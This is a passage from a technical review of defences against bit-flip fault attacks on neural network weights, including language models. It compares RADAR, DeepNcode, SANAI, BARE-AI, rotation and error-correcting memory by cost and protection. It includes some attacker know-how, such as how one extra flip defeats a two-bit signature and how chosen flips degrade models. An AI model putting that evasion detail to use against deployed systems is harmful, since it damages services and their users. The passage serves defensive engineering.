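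This kind of recovery can do more damage than the fault. In the random-flip test by Liu and Chen, the undefended Llama-2-7B failed in one of 1,000 trials, but with RADAR it failed in all 1,000. At the test's error rate, about 71% of the groups contain at least one flip, so RADAR can suppress much of the model to remove errors that the model would usually have tolerated. RADAR was designed for much sparser faults, but it also failed against deliberately chosen flips, with all eight models it protected exceeding a perplexity of 100 within 100 flips.

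A two-bit signature is also easy to evade. Liu and Chen needed only one extra bit flip in the same group to keep the signature unchanged for each of the three known single points of failure. A longer hash makes this harder. HASHTAG, a hash-based method, reportedly detected every attack on ResNet-18.

*DeepNcode* replaces each quantized weight with a longer codeword. A 4-bit weight takes 7 to 9 bits and an 8-bit weight takes 12 to 14, so the weights need 50% to 125% more memory. A single bit flip turns −1 into 7 in ordinary 4-bit storage, but the same change takes seven flips with the 7-bit code. One or two flips can't turn one codeword into another, so a decoder can detect them.

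The reported gains, about sevenfold for 4-bit networks and twelvefold for 8-bit ones, are based on attacks on ordinary networks, not encoded ones. The researchers calculated how many flips the same weight changes would take in the code. For an 8-bit ResNet-20, the number rises from 19 to 223. An attacker who knows the code would choose different changes. Turning −1 into 6 takes only three flips and does nearly as much damage as turning −1 into 7. The gain that the shortest codes guarantee is therefore closer to threefold.

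Decoding also takes time. It added 37% to the time a 4-bit ResNet-20 took to process one picture, and *DeepNcode* proposes to avoid this delay by decoding once per 1,000 pictures. The decoded weights must be stored between decodings, and if they are in ordinary memory, a single bit flip can again change one of them. The code covers only the quantized weights, and the paper leaves recovery to a separate procedure.

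### Repair information inside the weights

Check bits need no extra memory if the network has bits it can spare. *SANAI*, from November 2026, finds them in the layers that matter least:

1. It injects faults into one layer at a time to see which layers are most sensitive.
2. In those layers, it takes the top three or four bits of each weight and calculates parity bits for them. In the strong version, 88 parity bits can repair up to 12 flips among 48 weight bits.
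3. It hides the parity in the low bits of weights in the tolerant layers, using a secret key. The key also decides which weights share a codeword, so an attacker without it can't easily pile flips into one.
4. When the system loads the weights, a decoder with the key reads the parity and repairs the top bits.

When the method protects three bits per weight, the hidden bits fit only if the sensitive layers hold no more than about 48% of the weights. In the language models it protects four bits per weight, and the same formula gives a limit of about 41%. The tests hide up to five bits in one carrier weight, which leaves an 8-bit weight only three bits for its own value. The method therefore needs layers that tolerate coarse rounding. The CIFAR classifiers had such layers, and their clean accuracy barely changed, but 4-bit weights don't have enough room for the hidden bits.

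Repair works very well when the bit flips hit protected weights. After 500 chosen flips, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.1% without protection and 94.9% with it. On ImageNet, the same method repaired every damaged codeword in ResNet-18, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the flips also damaged some of the 90% of weights that were unprotected.

The SilentStriker attack used 160 bit flips to reduce Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on exam questions from 70% to 37%, and *SANAI* restored it to 70%. When 6% of the exposed bits were flipped at random, the protected Qwen2.5-7B kept its normal perplexity of 7.72, but its exam accuracy fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. The perplexity and accuracy figures come from different conditions, because some of the parity was stored in the damaged layers during the exam runs.

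An attacker who knew the code and which weights shared a codeword needed about 600 errors to match the damage that 26 flips did to an undefended Qwen2-0.5B. The method doesn't cover embeddings or the output layer. Its parity protects only quantized weights, so it would miss a flip in a bias or a scale.

Hassan and Rehman propose a similar design for floating-point networks. Their 16-bit format keeps 11 bits of each number and uses the other five for parity. It can repair a single bit flip in 13 of the 16 positions, and two or three neighbouring flips among the nine most important positions. Accuracy without faults fell by at most 0.4 points in six tests on small image networks. An earlier format stored its parity in supposedly constant bits, and it reduced the accuracy of one of the same networks from 79.6% to 1% before any fault occurred. Hassan and Rehman tested only random faults.

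### Watching the activations

BARE-AI, the monitor that Rahaman and colleagues published in October 2026, uses its counters and classifier to compare each layer's activations with a profile of the fault-free network. In principle, this can reveal a fault in any parameter, including a bias or a scale, if the fault changes the activations enough.

The classifier caught 95% to 98% of flips in the exponent of FP32 weights but only 70% to 75% of flips in the fraction, which usually do less harm. With a single random flip, the false-alarm rate was 4.2%. If that rate applied to every query, a service with a million queries a day would get 42,000 false alarms.

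After an alarm, BARE-AI finds the layers whose statistics have shifted most and resets their outlying weights to the layer's average. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. Llama-3.2-1B recovered only from 22% to 27%, far below its original 67.3%.

Sign flips are a problem for this repair because they leave a weight's size unchanged, so the filter can't distinguish a flipped weight from an undamaged large one. After 100 sign flips, the repair raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.3% to 46.9%. Elsewhere the paper lists a "recovery" of 94.1% for a ResNet-18 that an attack had also left at 29.3%. The undamaged network scored 93.1%, so 94.1% can hardly be its accuracy after repair.

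The monitor adds 9% to 12% to the running time, less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to the chip's area. With fewer counters, the added running time falls to 6.3% and the detection rate to 93.6%. These costs are for a tiny neural network designed for the chip, but all the reported detection rates are for a larger set of classifiers running as software on a GPU. Rahaman and colleagues estimated the host chip's area by scaling from an older research chip.

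### The costs side by side

Results marked with an asterisk don't come from bit flips chosen to attack the defended network, so they can't be compared with the others. The other results can't be ranked against each other either, because they come from different networks and attacks. Only the runtime overheads labelled H200 were measured in the same test.

| Defence | What it protects | Best reported result | Clean-accuracy cost | Running cost | Retraining |
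|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 instead of FP32 | Weights, against huge errors | VGG-11 kept 68.1% after a pulse; FP32 fell to 0.05%* | 0.1 points | A quarter of the memory | No |
| RA-BNN | Weights and activations | 37.1% on ImageNet after 5,000 flips | 8.2 points | 22% smaller than INT8 | From scratch |
| Lookup tables | Table entries | Lost 8 points with 20% of bits flipped* | Slight | No figure | From scratch |
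| Ranger | Activations | Harmful faults fell from 14.92% to 0.44%* | None | 0.53% more arithmetic | No |
| Rewiring | Critical weights | 2.4 to 4.2 times as many flips | 0.1 to 2.0 points | H200: decode 51% to 221% slower | No |
| Liu and Chen's rotation | INT8 weights of linear layers | Llama-2-7B at perplexity 5.31 after 100 flips | Very small | H200: decode 0.5% to 9.8% slower | No |
| Aegis | Answers from early exits | Backdoor success fell from 80% to 41% | 0.3 to 2.0 points | 41% to 54% less time, up to 3.2 times the storage | Exits only |
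| Output codewords | Class scores | 282 flips instead of 28 | 2.0 to 3.0 points | No figure | Yes |
| Shuffling and padding | Location of weights | Near-normal accuracy when flips hit old addresses* | At most 0.02 points | About 1% to 7% | No |
| Error-correcting memory | Everything in that memory | Repairs one flip per 64 bits of data* | None | 12.5% more raw memory, some speed | No |
| RADAR | Weights | Detected 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18* | None | H200: decode up to 131% slower | No |
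| *DeepNcode* | Quantized weights | 223 flips instead of 19, by calculation* | None | 50% to 125% more memory | No |
| *SANAI* | Top bits of up to 48% of weights | 94.9% after 500 flips; 10.1% without it | Almost none | 0.41% more chip area for a checker; software repairs | No |
| BARE-AI | Layers whose activations shift | ResNet-18 recovered from 0.1% to 67.4% | None | 9% to 12% more time, new chip | Detector only |

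### A small device without error-correcting memory

An attacker who holds the device can use an electromagnetic pulse, so a defence designed for only a few bit flips is not enough. INT8 weights are the obvious first choice because they also save memory. Activation bounds add almost no overhead, but they give little protection once all values are integers.

Among the repair methods, *SANAI* has been tested at error rates as high as those a pulse causes. With 12% of bits flipped across the whole network, including the weights that carry the parity, a ResNet-18 kept 89.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8% without protection. Nobody has tested it against a real pulse, which tends to damage neighbouring bits together.

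A simpler option is to keep a clean copy of the weights. An INT8 ResNet-18 takes up about 11 MB, and many devices have flash memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. The device could compare a hash of the working weights with a stored hash every few seconds and reload the clean copy if they differ. This check would miss a short glitch during a single query. BARE-AI might catch it, but only a company that designs its own chips can add the counters BARE-AI uses.

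### A language model in a data centre

For a large language model, error-correcting memory should come first because it works with any model and is the only option in the table that covers the weights, scales and program code. RADAR's protection is too weak to justify doubling the decode time, and a 50% increase in weight memory would be very expensive at this scale.

Rotation is a sensible second defense after error correction. It adds about 5% to the time Qwen2.5-7B takes to answer and limits the damage when bit flips in the linear layers get past error correction. *SANAI* may have lower overhead, but it protects less than half of the weights.

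### Where a design and a check help each other

If a check runs every T seconds, an attacker who flips r bits per second can flip about r × T bits between checks, and the network has to tolerate them all. A design that tolerates more flips therefore lets the operator check less often.

*DeepNcode* cites a Rowhammer attack that made 0.31 bit flips per second. The undefended language models in Liu and Chen's test failed after as few as two chosen flips, which would take about six seconds at that rate. The rotated models lasted at least 79 flips, or more than four minutes. Judging by the H200 figures, a full RADAR check of Qwen2.5-7B takes about 44 milliseconds. Running it for every token more than doubles the decode time, but running it every two minutes would add less than 0.1%. The operator would want a longer hash than RADAR's and a clean copy of the weights to reload. A faster attacker,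 or a better search for flips in rotated models, would shorten the safe interval between checks.

The other good combination uses rotation for the large linear weights and a runtime check for the small parts that rotation leaves exposed. In Qwen2.5-7B, rotation protects 6 GiB of linear weights, which the check would otherwise have to cover. An attacker could still flip a bit in the scales, the normalization weights or the rotation's own stored data, but these total only about 12 MiB (roughly 5 for the scales, 6.5 for the rotation data and less than 1 for the normalization weights). Checking this 0.2% of the model on every token should add well under 1% to the decode time, and keeping two spare copies would take another 24 MiB. The embeddings and the output layer are too large to check and copy this way and would need separate protection.

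Rotation is probably a poor match for BARE-AI, because activation monitors tend to miss the small errors that rotation leaves. A hash of the weights avoids this problem because any changed bit changes the hash, even if the output barely changes.
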